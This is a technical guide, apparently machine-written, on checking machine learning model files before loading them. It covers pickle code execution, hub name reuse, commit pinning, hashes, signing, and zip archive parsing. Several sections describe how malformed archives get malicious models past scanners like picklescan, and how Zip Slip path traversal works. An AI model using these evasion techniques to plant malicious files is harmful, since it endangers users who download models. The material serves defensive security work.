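# Checking machine learning model files before loading them: ONNX, HDF5 and zip archives

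## What a model file contains and what loading it does

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. To train the model, a program feeds it many examples, measures how far each answer is from the right one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training a large model takes a lot of computing, so most people who use one download a copy that someone else has trained, usually from a hub, a website where anyone can publish models. They download a model file, which is a file or set of files that stores the trained model.

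Serialisation turns objects in a computer's memory into bytes on a disk, and deserialisation turns those bytes back into objects. The library function that deserialises a model is called the loader. In PyTorch and Keras, two widely used libraries (or frameworks) for building models, the loaders are `torch.load` and `keras.models.load_model`. Unlike opening a photograph, loading a model in several common formats may run instructions that came with the file. Someone who has received a model file from outside therefore has to decide whether to load it before calling the loader, starting with what the file contains.

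### One small model, stored several ways

Take a layer with two inputs and one output. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the manual page on saving and loading, prints the numbers inside such a layer, and with them the layer computes

y = 0.6533·x₁ + 0.3413·x₂ − 0.1112

so that inputs of 1 and 2 give 1.2247. The three fixed numbers are the weights. (Specialists call the last one a bias, but it is a learned number like the others.) Frameworks keep weights in arrays called tensors, and at the usual four bytes per number this model's weights fill 12 bytes.

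A program also needs to know what to do with those 12 bytes. The file can describe this with a graph, which is a stored list of operations that leads from input to output. It can also use a configuration, which lists the layers and their settings and leaves the framework to supply the operations. Most files also carry metadata, such as a version number or the author's name. The container is the file format that stores all this together, and containers differ a good deal in how much of it they hold.

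PyTorch's `torch.save` writes an uncompressed zip archive. For the small layer, a folder called `data` would hold one file with the eight bytes of the two multipliers and another with the four bytes of the bias. Two short entries record the byte order and a version number. The last entry, `data.pkl`, is a pickle, which is a small program in Python's serialisation format. The loader runs it to rebuild a dictionary with the entries "weight" and "bias" and to attach the right bytes to each. PyTorch recommends saving only this dictionary. The recipient then gets three labelled numbers but not the calculation that uses them, so they have to create a two-input, one-output layer in their own code and copy the numbers in.

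A `.keras` file is a zip archive too. keras3's *save model*, a manual page for the R version of Keras, lists the members for a similarly small model: `metadata.json`, `config.json` and `model.weights.h5`. The weights are in an HDF5 file, a format from scientific computing that arranges arrays in folders inside a single file. The configuration is in JSON, a plain text format of names and values. *Save, serialize, and export models*, by Kovelamudi and Chollet, shows the configuration of a layer of this type. It records settings such as the number of outputs and whether there is a bias, and it identifies the method of choosing starting weights by the names of a Python module and a class inside that module. On loading, Keras finds the classes that the configuration names and calls their constructors with the recorded settings, so `config.json` can determine which Python code runs without containing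 any Python itself. The older Keras format, `.h5`, puts configuration and weights together in one HDF5 file.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format that many frameworks can export to, and it stores a model as a graph. The first example in ONNX's introduction is a linear regression. Its graph has two nodes, `MatMul` to multiply the input by the weights and `Add` to add the bias, and the same file stores the weights as named constants. The file is a single message in Protobuf, a compact binary encoding, and also includes the versions of the operator sets and free-form metadata fields. It contains no code for `MatMul`. A separate program, the runtime, matches each operator's name to its own implementation. ONNX's specification describes a graph as a "side-effect-free computation", which produces its output and changes nothing else. That fits multiplying and adding, but the format also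 allows custom operators, whose behaviour depends on whatever extra code the user has installed.

TensorFlow's SavedModel is a directory containing a `saved_model.pb` file, which holds the graph, a `variables` folder for the weights and an `assets` folder for any other files the model needs. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* describes the contents as "a complete TensorFlow program", and recipients should treat a SavedModel as a program.

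The simplest containers hold little besides numbers. An `.npz` file, from the numerical library NumPy, is a zip archive with one member per array. Each member begins with a text header giving the array's type and shape. NumPy pads this header to a multiple of 64 bytes, so for the small layer it is much larger than the data. The safetensors format similarly stores raw tensors and their metadata, but in a single file, and the model's architecture is defined elsewhere (Thoemmes, 2024, *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats*). GGUF, the format of the language-model program llama.cpp, adds settings and a vocabulary to the tensors and names an architecture that the program must already support.

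### Whole models and weights, code and data

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) classified the formats of five frameworks by two criteria in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. The first is whether the file alone is enough to restore the model. They call such a file self-contained, unlike one that holds only the weights or only the configuration. The second is whether the file stores code objects directly, as a pickle does, or describes the model as data for the loader to interpret, as JSON does.

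Some formats are hard to classify as either data or code. Keras's Lambda layer wraps an arbitrary Python function, and saving the layer can put the function's bytecode (Python's compiled form) into a configuration that otherwise looks harmless. The skops format, made for scikit-learn, is a zip archive whose JSON file lists the Python types to build. Digregorio and colleagues don't classify `.npz`, safetensors or GGUF, but these are easy to classify with the same tests.

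| Format | Whole model or weights only | Code objects or data |
|---|---|---|
| `.pt`, `.pth` | Either, depending on what the sender saved | Code objects: a pickle in both cases |
| `.keras` | Whole model | Data (JSON), plus bytecode if there is a Lambda layer |
| `.h5` | Whole model in the older Keras format; weights only if saved as `.weights.h5` | Data, plus bytecode if a whole model has a Lambda layer |
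| `.npz` | Weights only | Data, except that an array of Python objects is a pickle |
| `.skops` | Whole model | Data (JSON) naming the types to build |
| `.onnx` | Whole model | Data (protobuf): a graph of named operators |
| SavedModel | Whole model | Data (protobuf): a graph of TensorFlow operations |
| safetensors | Weights only | Data |
| GGUF | Whole model, for a program that knows the architecture | Data |

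The right-hand column doesn't show whether a format is safe to load. A SavedModel stores its graph as data, yet TensorFlow's security policy states that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code", because the operations a graph can call can do almost anything. Thoemmes lists SavedModel among the formats that cannot carry a code-execution exploit, but TensorFlow's developers are the better authority on this point.

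PyTorch files always contain a pickle, but since version 2.6 `torch.load` has used the `weights_only` setting by default, which lets the pickle build tensors and a few primitive types and bars it from importing anything else. This is an allowlist, which refuses everything not on it, whereas a denylist refuses only what is on it. Allowlists reject some harmless files, which tempts users to add exceptions, but denylists are worse for files from strangers because they let through every danger their authors failed to think of. NumPy is stricter and refuses all pickled arrays by default.

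The skops loader also uses an allowlist. It builds only types that the library or the user has marked as trusted, and the format cannot store arbitrary Python functions. Even so, the skops project advises loading files only from trusted sources, and Digregorio and colleagues found ways past the checks in both skops and Keras. A member of Google's security team told them that "models are code", and they argue that the danger grows with how much a file can make the loader construct, whatever the encoding.

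Weights-only files require much less trust in the sender, but they don't include the code that defines the model. If the recipient downloads safe weights and then runs a Python script from the same stranger, the safe weights add very little protection.

### Five ways a model file can do harm

Loading a model file can run code. Pickle files allow this by design, and so did Lambda layers in Keras before version 2.13 (CVE-2024-3660). A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies a disclosed software vulnerability by year and serial number. CVE numbers are useful for looking up which versions have a fix, but they are a poor measure of which formats are safe, because a dangerous feature can go for years without one if it works as its makers intended. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports in its advisory *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow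 Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that Google considered the Lambda problem sufficiently documented and therefore not a vulnerability. CERT/CC issued a CVE number anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade. TensorFlow's policy likewise excludes harm that arises only from running untrusted models.

CERT/CC also worried that users wrongly expect a model to run only the trusted library's code, and only to compute a prediction. A survey by Digregorio and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They showed 53 people with practical experience of loading or sharing models a PyTorch call with the `weights_only` protection switched off, and only 28 named arbitrary code execution as a concern. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and professional contacts.

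Code may also run only at inference, when the model receives an input and computes an answer. For this reason, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) treat loading, inference and training as separate phases in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They point to attacks that show no visible effects during loading and then misuse the framework's own functions during a prediction. In each phase they look at effects on the machine, such as opened files, network connections and new processes. A test load with no visible effects is weak evidence that inference and training are safe.

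A third danger is that loading or running the model reads or writes other files. Some containers may legitimately refer to a second file by its path, for instance when the weights are too large for one file. Path traversal abuses this with a crafted path or link that reaches a file outside the intended folder. The path may contain steps up to parent folders, or it may look ordinary but lead to a symbolic link, a small entry that holds the path of another file and that programs follow automatically. A hard link is harder to notice because it is a second name for the same stored file and contains no path to inspect. Reading the wrong file can load a password or private key into the model's tensors, and the model's output may then reveal it. Writing to the wrong file can damage the system or plant code that runs later. Even a file that contains only weights can make a program read or write the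 wrong file. In an example from TensorFlow, a program builds a file path from a text value stored among a model's variables, so whoever supplies the variables chooses the path.

The file may corrupt the memory of the parser, the part of the loader that interprets the file's bytes. Framework developers often write parsers in C or C++, which do not check every access to memory. If the file declares a length or position that does not match its contents, a parser that doesn't check these values reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. This may crash the program or give an attacker control of it. According to PyTorch, `weights_only` does not rule this out, and memory corruption can also occur after a clean load, when the user's own code takes positions from a loaded tensor and writes to them. The setting also does not stop a file from exhausting the machine's memory or hanging the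 program, though these problems are less serious.

Finally, a model file may carry hidden data, either inside the weights or in parts of the container that the loader skips. This data does nothing until another program extracts it. A user can also include hidden data by accident. When a user saves the first five values of a 999-value tensor in PyTorch, the archive contains all 999, because `torch.save` stores the whole underlying block of memory. Anyone who loads the file sees only a five-value tensor.

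### The attacker

The attacker to guard against can create, alter and distribute a model file, but has no access to the recipient's computer and cannot change its software, its configuration or the options passed to the loader (Digregorio et al., 2025). To compromise the machine, this attacker publishes the file on a hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or sends it directly, for example by email. Inspecting the container does not reveal whether someone has trained a model to give wrong or biased answers, which is a separate problem.

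Such attackers exist, though nobody has a firm count. Digregorio and colleagues cite 91 malicious models found during three months of monitoring Hugging Face, a hub with more than 2.1 million models. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions there and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI's figures are certainly too high as an estimate of attacks, since a flag may only indicate a feature that could be misused.

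The person loading a file controls settings such as `weights_only`. An attacker cannot change them on someone else's machine, but can write installation notes that ask the recipient to turn `weights_only` off. The request will not look odd, because when `torch.load` rejects a file, the error message lists turning `weights_only` off as one of two remedies, with a warning to do so only for a trusted source.

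## Fixing the source, version and hash before opening the file

Checking a model file is only useful if the loader later reads the same bytes. A recipient can easily inspect one copy and load another, because many loading functions accept a model's name instead of a file and download whatever is currently on the hub under that name. Before opening the file, the recipient should therefore establish who published it, which version it is and which bytes it contains.

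### How a hub finds a file

On Hugging Face, each model is a repository managed by Git, a program that keeps the past versions of a set of files. Users request a model by its author and name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Git stores each version as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a long number calculated from the content. Branches and tags are readable labels for commits. A branch, usually named `main`, moves to the newest commit with every update. A tag such as `v1.0` normally stays on one commit, but the owner can move it.

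Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* states that the download functions fetch the latest version on `main` by default. A program can therefore receive a different model tomorrow without any change to its own code. Usually this happens because the model's owner has corrected or improved something, but anyone who steals the owner's password can also update the model.

The name can also pass to someone else. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an author deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and publish a new model at the old address. Until someone does, programs that still use the address fail with a "not found" error, which gives their users some warning. Users get no such warning if the author transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, for instance after a company takeover, because Hugging Face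 redirects requests to the new address. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model. Users can spot the risk beforehand by checking whether a request redirects to a different author and the original author's page no longer exists.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that list Hugging Face models in their catalogues. They looked for listed models whose authors had disappeared, registered one of the abandoned author names for each service, and uploaded a model that connected back to their own servers. Both services deployed the replacement, which gave the researchers access to the environment running it. Google now scans daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment. But the researchers also found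 thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. A listing in a large company's catalogue is therefore weak evidence of who made a model.

Attackers can also register a new name instead of taking over an abandoned one. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organisations on Hugging Face whose names resemble or exactly match those of known companies. The best defence is to take the repository's address from the publisher's own website or paper, not from a search on the hub.

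### Pinning a commit

To pin a download, the user specifies the hash of one commit. With Hugging Face's command-line tool, this looks as follows:

```
hf download AIOrg/Translator_v1 \
  --revision 877b84a8f93f2d619faa2a6e514a32beef88ab0a \
  --local-dir translator
```

The Python functions have a `revision` parameter that does the same. Hugging Face requires the full 40-character hash, not the seven-character short form that Git users often write. The repository's history on the hub lists the hashes. Someone who has already downloaded a model without pinning it can also find the hash on their disk. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the local cache has a `snapshots` folder with one subfolder for each downloaded commit, named after its hash.

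Pinning protects against both updates and name reuse. If an attacker takes over an abandoned name, the new repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. Pinning doesn't help against lookalikes or a model that was malicious from the start, because the pinned version is already bad.

Few projects pin their models. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, searched 50,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. They rated 1,618 of these (97%) unsafe, 48 partly safe and two safe. They rightly counted a branch or version tag as unpinned, since either can later lead to different content. These figures measure exposure and do not show that anyone attacked the projects. Developers can look for the same mistake in their own code with Bandit, a Python security scanner whose *B615* check flags downloads that lack a commit hash.

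Even with a pin, some software may fetch files from elsewhere. vLLM, a program for serving language models, applied the pinned revision to a model's main weights but not always to its other files. For the Kimi-Audio model, it took the audio component from the default branch of the same repository. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* lists several such cases under CVE-2026-47155, which vLLM's developers have since fixed. The advisory reports no attacks. It is safer to download the complete pinned repository into a folder, point the loader at that folder and set `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, which stops Hugging Face's library from contacting the hub. A missing file then causes an error instead of a silent download.

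### Recording a hash, and what it proves

Pinning works only where the hub keeps versions, and it relies on the hub to deliver the right content. A SHA-256 hash works for any file, including one that arrives by email. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known way to construct two files with the same hash. Git's commit hashes normally use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed such pairs, so SHA-256 hashes are worth recording for pinned files too.

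On Linux, these commands record the hash of every file in the downloaded folder and check them again later:

```
cd translator
rm -r .cache/huggingface
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + > ../translator.sha256
sha256sum -c ../translator.sha256
```

The second line removes the download tool's own records, which Hugging Face says is safe. The last line reports files that have changed or disappeared, but not new ones, so the recipient should also compare the list of files.

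A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but its value as a check depends on where the reference hash came from. If the recipient calculated it after the download, a match shows that the file hasn't changed since then. If the publisher supplied it through a separate channel, such as a signed email or the company's website, a match shows that the recipient has the file the publisher meant to release. A match with a hash stored next to the file mainly shows that the download arrived undamaged, since anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

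Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes the command `hf cache verify` as comparing local files with their checksums on the hub. The command can find a damaged download or a file that someone has altered on the user's disk, but it cannot detect a malicious upload.

In CVE-2026-28500, the function `onnx.hub.load` treated such a comparison as a security check. It downloaded an ONNX model from a GitHub repository and compared the model's SHA-256 hash with the one listed in a manifest, a list of files and their expected hashes. According to GitHub's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* (2026), the manifest was in the same repository as the model. An attacker who owned the repository could therefore write a manifest that made any file pass the check.

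The remaining protection was a warning, shown if ONNX did not trust the repository, with a prompt asking whether to continue. With `silent=True`, the function skipped both and downloaded the model. Automated pipelines have a reason to use that setting, since nobody is there to answer the prompt. The setting let a dangerous model reach the loader unnoticed, though it did not itself run code or steal files. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the model could then expose private keys or cloud passwords when combined with flaws in file handling.

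ONNX's developers fixed the problem by removing the feature. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) lists 1.21.0 as the fixed version, although NVD's description still reports no known patched version, which was true at publication in March 2026. Users of 1.20.1 or earlier should upgrade and not rely on the function's hash check in the meantime.

### Signing a model

A signature addresses the problem of where the reference hash comes from by tying the list of hashes to an identity. It uses a pair of keys: the signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to produce the signature, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for doing this with models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe.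 The format works with ordinary keys and company certificates, but also with Sigstore, a free service that spares publishers the work of guarding a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the following process as the default:

1. The signing program calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and writes the paths and hashes into a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, a service that vouches for an account such as a work email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new public key. The certificate is valid only for long enough to sign one model.
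3. The program signs the manifest with the private key. One signature therefore covers all the listed files, including configuration as well as weights.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record of signing events. A company can watch the log for models that someone has signed in its name without permission.
5. The publisher uploads the signature file with the model. It includes the certificate and proof of the log entry, so recipients can still check the signature after the certificate has expired.

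The recipient installs the `model-signing` package and states whose signature to expect:

```
model_signing verify translator \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity releases@example.org \
  --identity_provider https://accounts.example.org
```

The program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature, the identity and the log entry. The recipient must get the expected identity from a reliable source, not from the downloaded folder, because attackers can also use Sigstore to produce valid signatures under their own email addresses. IBM, for example, publishes the identity it uses to sign its Granite models and the full command for checking them.

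Which files the signature covers also matters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates and metadata that people often edit afterwards. (A template is the text pattern that turns a user's messages into the model's input.) The paper's attack uses these unsigned files, and signing and verifying the whole bundle prevents it. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the verifier accept files missing from the manifest. This is convenient when a folder contains harmless extra files, but it also lets through a script that an attacker has added, so recipients should leave the option off for models from outside.

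Publishers have started to adopt the format. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) records that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that systems which download and serve models still leave verification to a manual step, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures before a model starts. On open hubs, publishers rarely sign complete bundles. Many users also download quantised copies, in which someone has rounded the weights to save memory. Rounding changes the bytes, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches, and whoever made the copy has to sign it again.

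A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the signed files have not changed since they were signed. It does not show that the files are harmless, and a signed pickle can still run code. A publisher may knowingly sign a malicious model, or may build on someone else's model without noticing what is in it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can also sign as the publisher.

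### Choosing a source and closing the gap before loading

The recipient should preferably choose a model whose complete folder is signed by a known publisher, and pin the commit as well. If there is no signature, a pinned commit from the publisher's confirmed repository, with recorded SHA-256 hashes, is a reasonable second choice. It is weaker evidence of who made the file but equally good evidence that the file stays the same. An unpinned source is acceptable for browsing but not for loading, because an inspection applies only to the version inspected. For sensitive uses, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the repository, then copying it to storage the user controls, which also protects against the original disappearing.

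An attacker needs very little time to swap a file. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation and similar models, used to fetch a repository's configuration first and check whether it called for custom code, which needs the user's permission through the `trust_remote_code` setting. It then downloaded the rest in a separate request. Unless the user had pinned a commit, both requests fetched the latest version, so an owner who updated the repository in between could pass the check with one commit and deliver code in the next. OSV's *Diffusers* (2026) advisory reports an interval of about half a second in local testing. That is too short to target a particular person reliably, but an attacker who kept switching a popular repository between the two versions would catch some of its users. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-45804, and users who had pinned a commit were never exposed.

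The same gap exists on the recipient's computer if other people or programs can write to the folder. After the download, the recipient should move the files to a folder that only their account can change, run all inspections on that copy, and repeat the hash check immediately before loading. For a model in a single file, a program can close the gap completely by reading the file into memory once, hashing those bytes and passing the same bytes to the loader. For example, `torch.load` accepts an in-memory file as well as a path.

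## Identifying the format and checking a zip archive

With a fixed copy of the file in a private folder, the recipient can find out which format it is in. The extension is a poor guide because anyone can rename a file. The opening bytes are more reliable, since most formats start with a signature, a short fixed sequence by which programs recognise them. On Linux or macOS, this command prints the first 16 bytes in hexadecimal without interpreting them:

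```
xxd -l 16 model.pt
```

| Format | Opening bytes | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Zip | `50 4B 03 04` | The first two are "PK" in text. Current `.pt`, `.keras`, `.npz` and `.skops` files are all zip archives |
| HDF5 | `89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A` | Contains "HDF" |
| GGUF | `47 47 55 46` | "GGUF" |
| NumPy array (`.npy`) | `93 4E 55 4D 50 59` | Contains "NUMPY" |
| Raw pickle | `80`, then `02` to `05` | The second byte is the version of the pickle format |
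| safetensors | No signature | Eight bytes give the length of the header, which normally starts with `7B`, an opening brace |
| ONNX | No signature | Usually begins with `08` |

An ONNX file has no signature because it is a bare Protobuf message, which is a series of fields with no header before the first. Each field is preceded by a number that encodes its identity and type. ONNX files usually begin with the byte `08` because field 1, the format version, is an integer. This byte is not a reliable identifier, because TensorFlow's `saved_model.pb` begins with `08` for the same reason and Protobuf allows fields in any order. The recipient can therefore only rule out the other formats and then check whether an ONNX parser accepts the file.

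The oldest versions of pickle have no signature, and a compressed pickle starts with the compressor's signature, so a file that doesn't begin with `80` may still be a pickle. HDF5 libraries look for their signature at byte 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on, as well as at the start of a file, which lets users put other data in front. Model files don't need this, so a recipient who expects HDF5 should refuse a file whose signature is not at the start.

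Security tools have mistakenly relied on file extensions. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle to Hugging Face under several names. The hub runs picklescan, an open-source program that searches pickles for dangerous imports. Picklescan recognised the file when its name ended in `.h5`, `.onnx`, `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" for `.json`, `.skops` and `.keras`. The security company JFrog found a related flaw, CVE-2025-10155, described in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). When a raw pickle had a PyTorch extension such as `.bin`, picklescan tried to read it only as a PyTorch file, failed and missed the malicious content. PyTorch identified the file by its contents and loaded the pickle. Picklescan's developer fixed this in version 0.0.31.

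### A correct test followed by the wrong loader

Recognising the format doesn't help if the program then chooses a more dangerous loader. The skops library's `Card` class loads a model while producing a documentation page for it. Before version 0.13.0, the class checked whether the file was a zip archive and, if so, used skops's own loader with its allowlist of types. Otherwise, it passed the file without warning to joblib, a library that rebuilds objects from pickles without any such restriction.

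To exploit this flaw (CVE-2025-54886), an attacker therefore only had to name a malicious pickle `model.skops`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1925* (2026), the pickle's code ran as soon as the user created the `Card` object, whatever types the user had listed as trusted.

Digregorio and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, note that the test checked the file's actual format, not its extension. The test correctly identified files that weren't zips, but the code then tried another loader when it should have stopped. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit joblib explicitly with an `allow_pickle` argument. Recipients can likewise decide in advance which format a file should have and refuse it if the opening bytes differ.

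Programs may also differ in whether they treat a file as a zip archive. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* shows that `torch.load` checks only the first four bytes. A comment in the code describes this test as stricter than Python's `zipfile.is_zipfile`. Python's function looks for a record at the end of the archive, so it accepts an archive with other data in front of it. If a file starts with a pickle and ends with a zip archive, a scanner that uses Python's test may inspect the archive while PyTorch loads the pickle.

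### How a zip archive works

A zip archive holds a series of files, called members. Each member has a local header followed by its data. The local header contains the name, a set of flags, the compression method, a checksum, and the size before and after compression. The central directory follows the last member and has one entry per member. Each entry repeats the information in the local header and adds the header's position in the archive and the member's type and permissions. The archive finishes with an end record, which gives the number of entries and the position of the central directory.

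Programs traditionally read a zip archive from back to front, as heise online's *Archive abysses* describes. They find the end record, use it to locate the central directory, and use the directory's entries to find each local header. A program can also read the local headers in order from the front, which is convenient when the file is still arriving over a network. This method relies on the local headers, while reading from the back relies mainly on the central directory. In a normal archive, the local headers and the directory agree about each member, so both methods give the same result.

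The flags are single bits that specify how to read a member. One marks it as encrypted. Another means that the sizes and checksum come after the data and the local header contains zeros in their place. `torch.save` sets this second flag, so a checker must compare the directory with the values after the data, not with the zeros. The checksum, known as a CRC, is a 32-bit number calculated from the uncompressed data. It detects accidental damage but doesn't protect against an attacker, who can calculate a new one.

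Archives with very large files or very many members use an extension called ZIP64. It adds a second end record, which has room for larger numbers, and a locator that gives that record's position. PyTorch writes ZIP64 archives by default, even for small models.

The duplication goes back to 1989, when people split large archives across several floppy disks. Larson (2025) explains in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* that the format lets a program update a member by adding a new one with the same name at the end of the archive, and delete a member by removing only its entry in the directory. A valid archive can therefore contain two members with the same name, or a complete member that the directory doesn't list. Different programs may extract different files from it.

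### When the scanner and the loader disagree

The widely used Python package installer uv had this problem until August 2025. It read zip archives from the front and did not compare the members with the central directory. According to the advisory text that Miggo reproduces, an attacker could build an archive from which uv extracted malicious files and other installers extracted harmless ones. The Python package index, PyPI, and the usual inspection tools read archives the same way as the other installers, so a malware scan could have missed files that uv would install. Astral, which makes uv, reports that nobody found malicious archives of this kind on PyPI.

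Checking the SHA-256 hash doesn't prevent this, because both installers receive the same bytes and the hash matches even though the extracted files differ.

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 zip parsers in 19 programming languages on the same altered archives. Almost every pair of parsers gave different results for at least one archive. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types, ten of them previously unknown, and used the differences to get past secure email gateways and to tamper with signed Java archives without invalidating the signature.

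A model file's scanner and loader need to read the archive the same way. Picklescan opens PyTorch archives with Python's `zipfile` module, but PyTorch uses its own, more tolerant reader. In 2025, researchers reported three ways to create an archive that stopped picklescan but still loaded in PyTorch. Sonatype, a software supply chain company, describes two in *CVE-2025-1944* and *CVE-2025-1945*, and JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) describes the third.

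| CVE | Inconsistency in the archive | Effect on picklescan | Effect on PyTorch | Fixed in picklescan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1944 | A member has one name in its local header and another in the directory | Stops with an error | Loads the model | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | Flags describe a member wrongly, for example as encrypted | Stops with an error | Ignores the flags and loads the model | 0.0.23 |
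| CVE-2025-10156 | A checksum does not match the data | Stops with an error | Loads the model | 0.0.31 |

JFrog found that PyTorch accepts wrong checksums because its developers disable the checksum test when they build the library. In all three cases, picklescan detected that something was wrong. The attack succeeds only if a person or an automated pipeline treats a scan that ended in an error as one that found nothing.

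A disagreement also matters only if the loader accepts the file. In March 2026, a technique called Zombie Zip received a CVE number, CVE-2026-0866, for hiding content from most antivirus programs. The archive's headers mark a member as uncompressed although its data is compressed. But Stevens (2026) points out in *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)* that ordinary zip programs cannot open such a file, so the attacker also needs a special program on the victim's machine. CERT/CC has since retracted its note because the issue did not meet the criteria for a vulnerability.

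### Refusing inconsistent archives

The sources disagree on the remedy. Sonatype recommends a more tolerant parser, so that the scanner carries on despite small inconsistencies. This helps a hub that wants to find as many malicious files as possible, but it is not enough for a recipient. The scanner's parser would have to resolve every inconsistency in the same way as the loader's, and results from You and colleagues suggest that this is nearly impossible. JFrog advises organisations to remove a model if an automated scan fails for any reason, which is the better rule for someone deciding whether to load a file.

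A scan provides evidence about the load only if the scanner and loader extract the same contents. If the archive's two descriptions of a member agree, the programs are unlikely to differ. If the descriptions disagree, the recipient can't tell from the scan what the loader will extract, and should refuse the file. Larson's paper offers some support for this approach. Of the parsers tested, the `ronomon/zip` library had the fewest disagreements. Its developers deliberately made it reject ambiguous archives, although this meant rejecting some valid ones too.

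Asking for a clean copy is much easier than repairing the archive. A recipient could extract the members with one program, inspect them, and pack them into a new archive, but this relies on a guess about which of the two descriptions is correct, and the new archive won't match the publisher's hash and signature. An attacker may also have created the inconsistency on purpose.

Refusing every inconsistent file will also block some that aren't malicious. JFrog demonstrated the checksum problem with `jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, a public model on Hugging Face whose file has a known checksum error. PyTorch also lets users turn off checksum calculation when saving. According to its manual, unzipping the resulting file may fail, although `torch.load` still works.

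Ambiguous zip archives are probably rare. Before PyPI began rejecting them in August 2025, its maintainers examined the 15,000 most downloaded projects. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) reports that 13,460 of the 13,468 projects that published packages in a zip format had no problems. These figures cover software packages, not models, but most model archives also come from a few standard functions that write consistent headers.

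### Members that land outside the folder

Some programs unpack an archive to disk before loading the model. Because a member's name can include folders, this step is open to path traversal, often called Zip Slip when it happens through an archive.

JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes a vulnerability (CVE-2023-5245) in MLeap, a library for deploying models. When MLeap ran a TensorFlow SavedModel packed as a zip archive, it unpacked every file without checking where the file would be written. A malicious model could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine and possibly run code as a result. MLeap unpacked the archive only when the program passed the model its first input, so creating the model object would not have revealed the attack.

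An archive can also contain a symbolic link to another folder, followed by a member whose path goes through that link. The Zero Day Initiative (2025), a programme that reports flaws to software makers, disclosed a flaw of this type in 7-Zip, a popular program for unpacking archives. Version 25.00 fixed it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* lists the patterns to look for in member names: two dots for the parent folder, a slash or backslash at the start, `~` for the home folder, `$` for a system variable, and a Windows drive letter such as `C:`. It recommends removing malicious members if possible and rejecting the archive otherwise. Removing them is a bad idea when the file comes from a stranger, because nobody adds such a member by accident and the rest of the file comes from the same person.

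According to the same page, NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for speech and language models, packs models into archives. Some of these archives use tar, an older format than zip with similar problems. Python can filter out dangerous members when it unpacks a tar file, and has done so by default since version 3.14. Larson lists several ways that researchers found in 2025 to get around the filter, including one rated critical, so it is important to keep Python up to date.

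`torch.load` reads members directly from the archive without unpacking them onto the disk, but running `unzip` to inspect the archive does unpack them. Listing the members first is safer, for example with `python -m zipfile -l model.pt`, which prints names and sizes without extracting anything.

### Checking the sizes

Because `torch.save` doesn't compress members, simple arithmetic shows whether their sizes are plausible. Take a tensor of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in float32, a type that uses four bytes per number. It needs

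1,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 4,000,000 bytes.

The member that holds this tensor must be exactly 4,000,000 bytes both before and after compression, and the whole archive must be slightly larger. A bigger member contains numbers that the tensor doesn't use, perhaps because the sender saved a small part of a large tensor, or because someone has hidden data there. The same calculation works roughly for a whole model, so one with 7 billion weights at two bytes each should take up about 14 GB.

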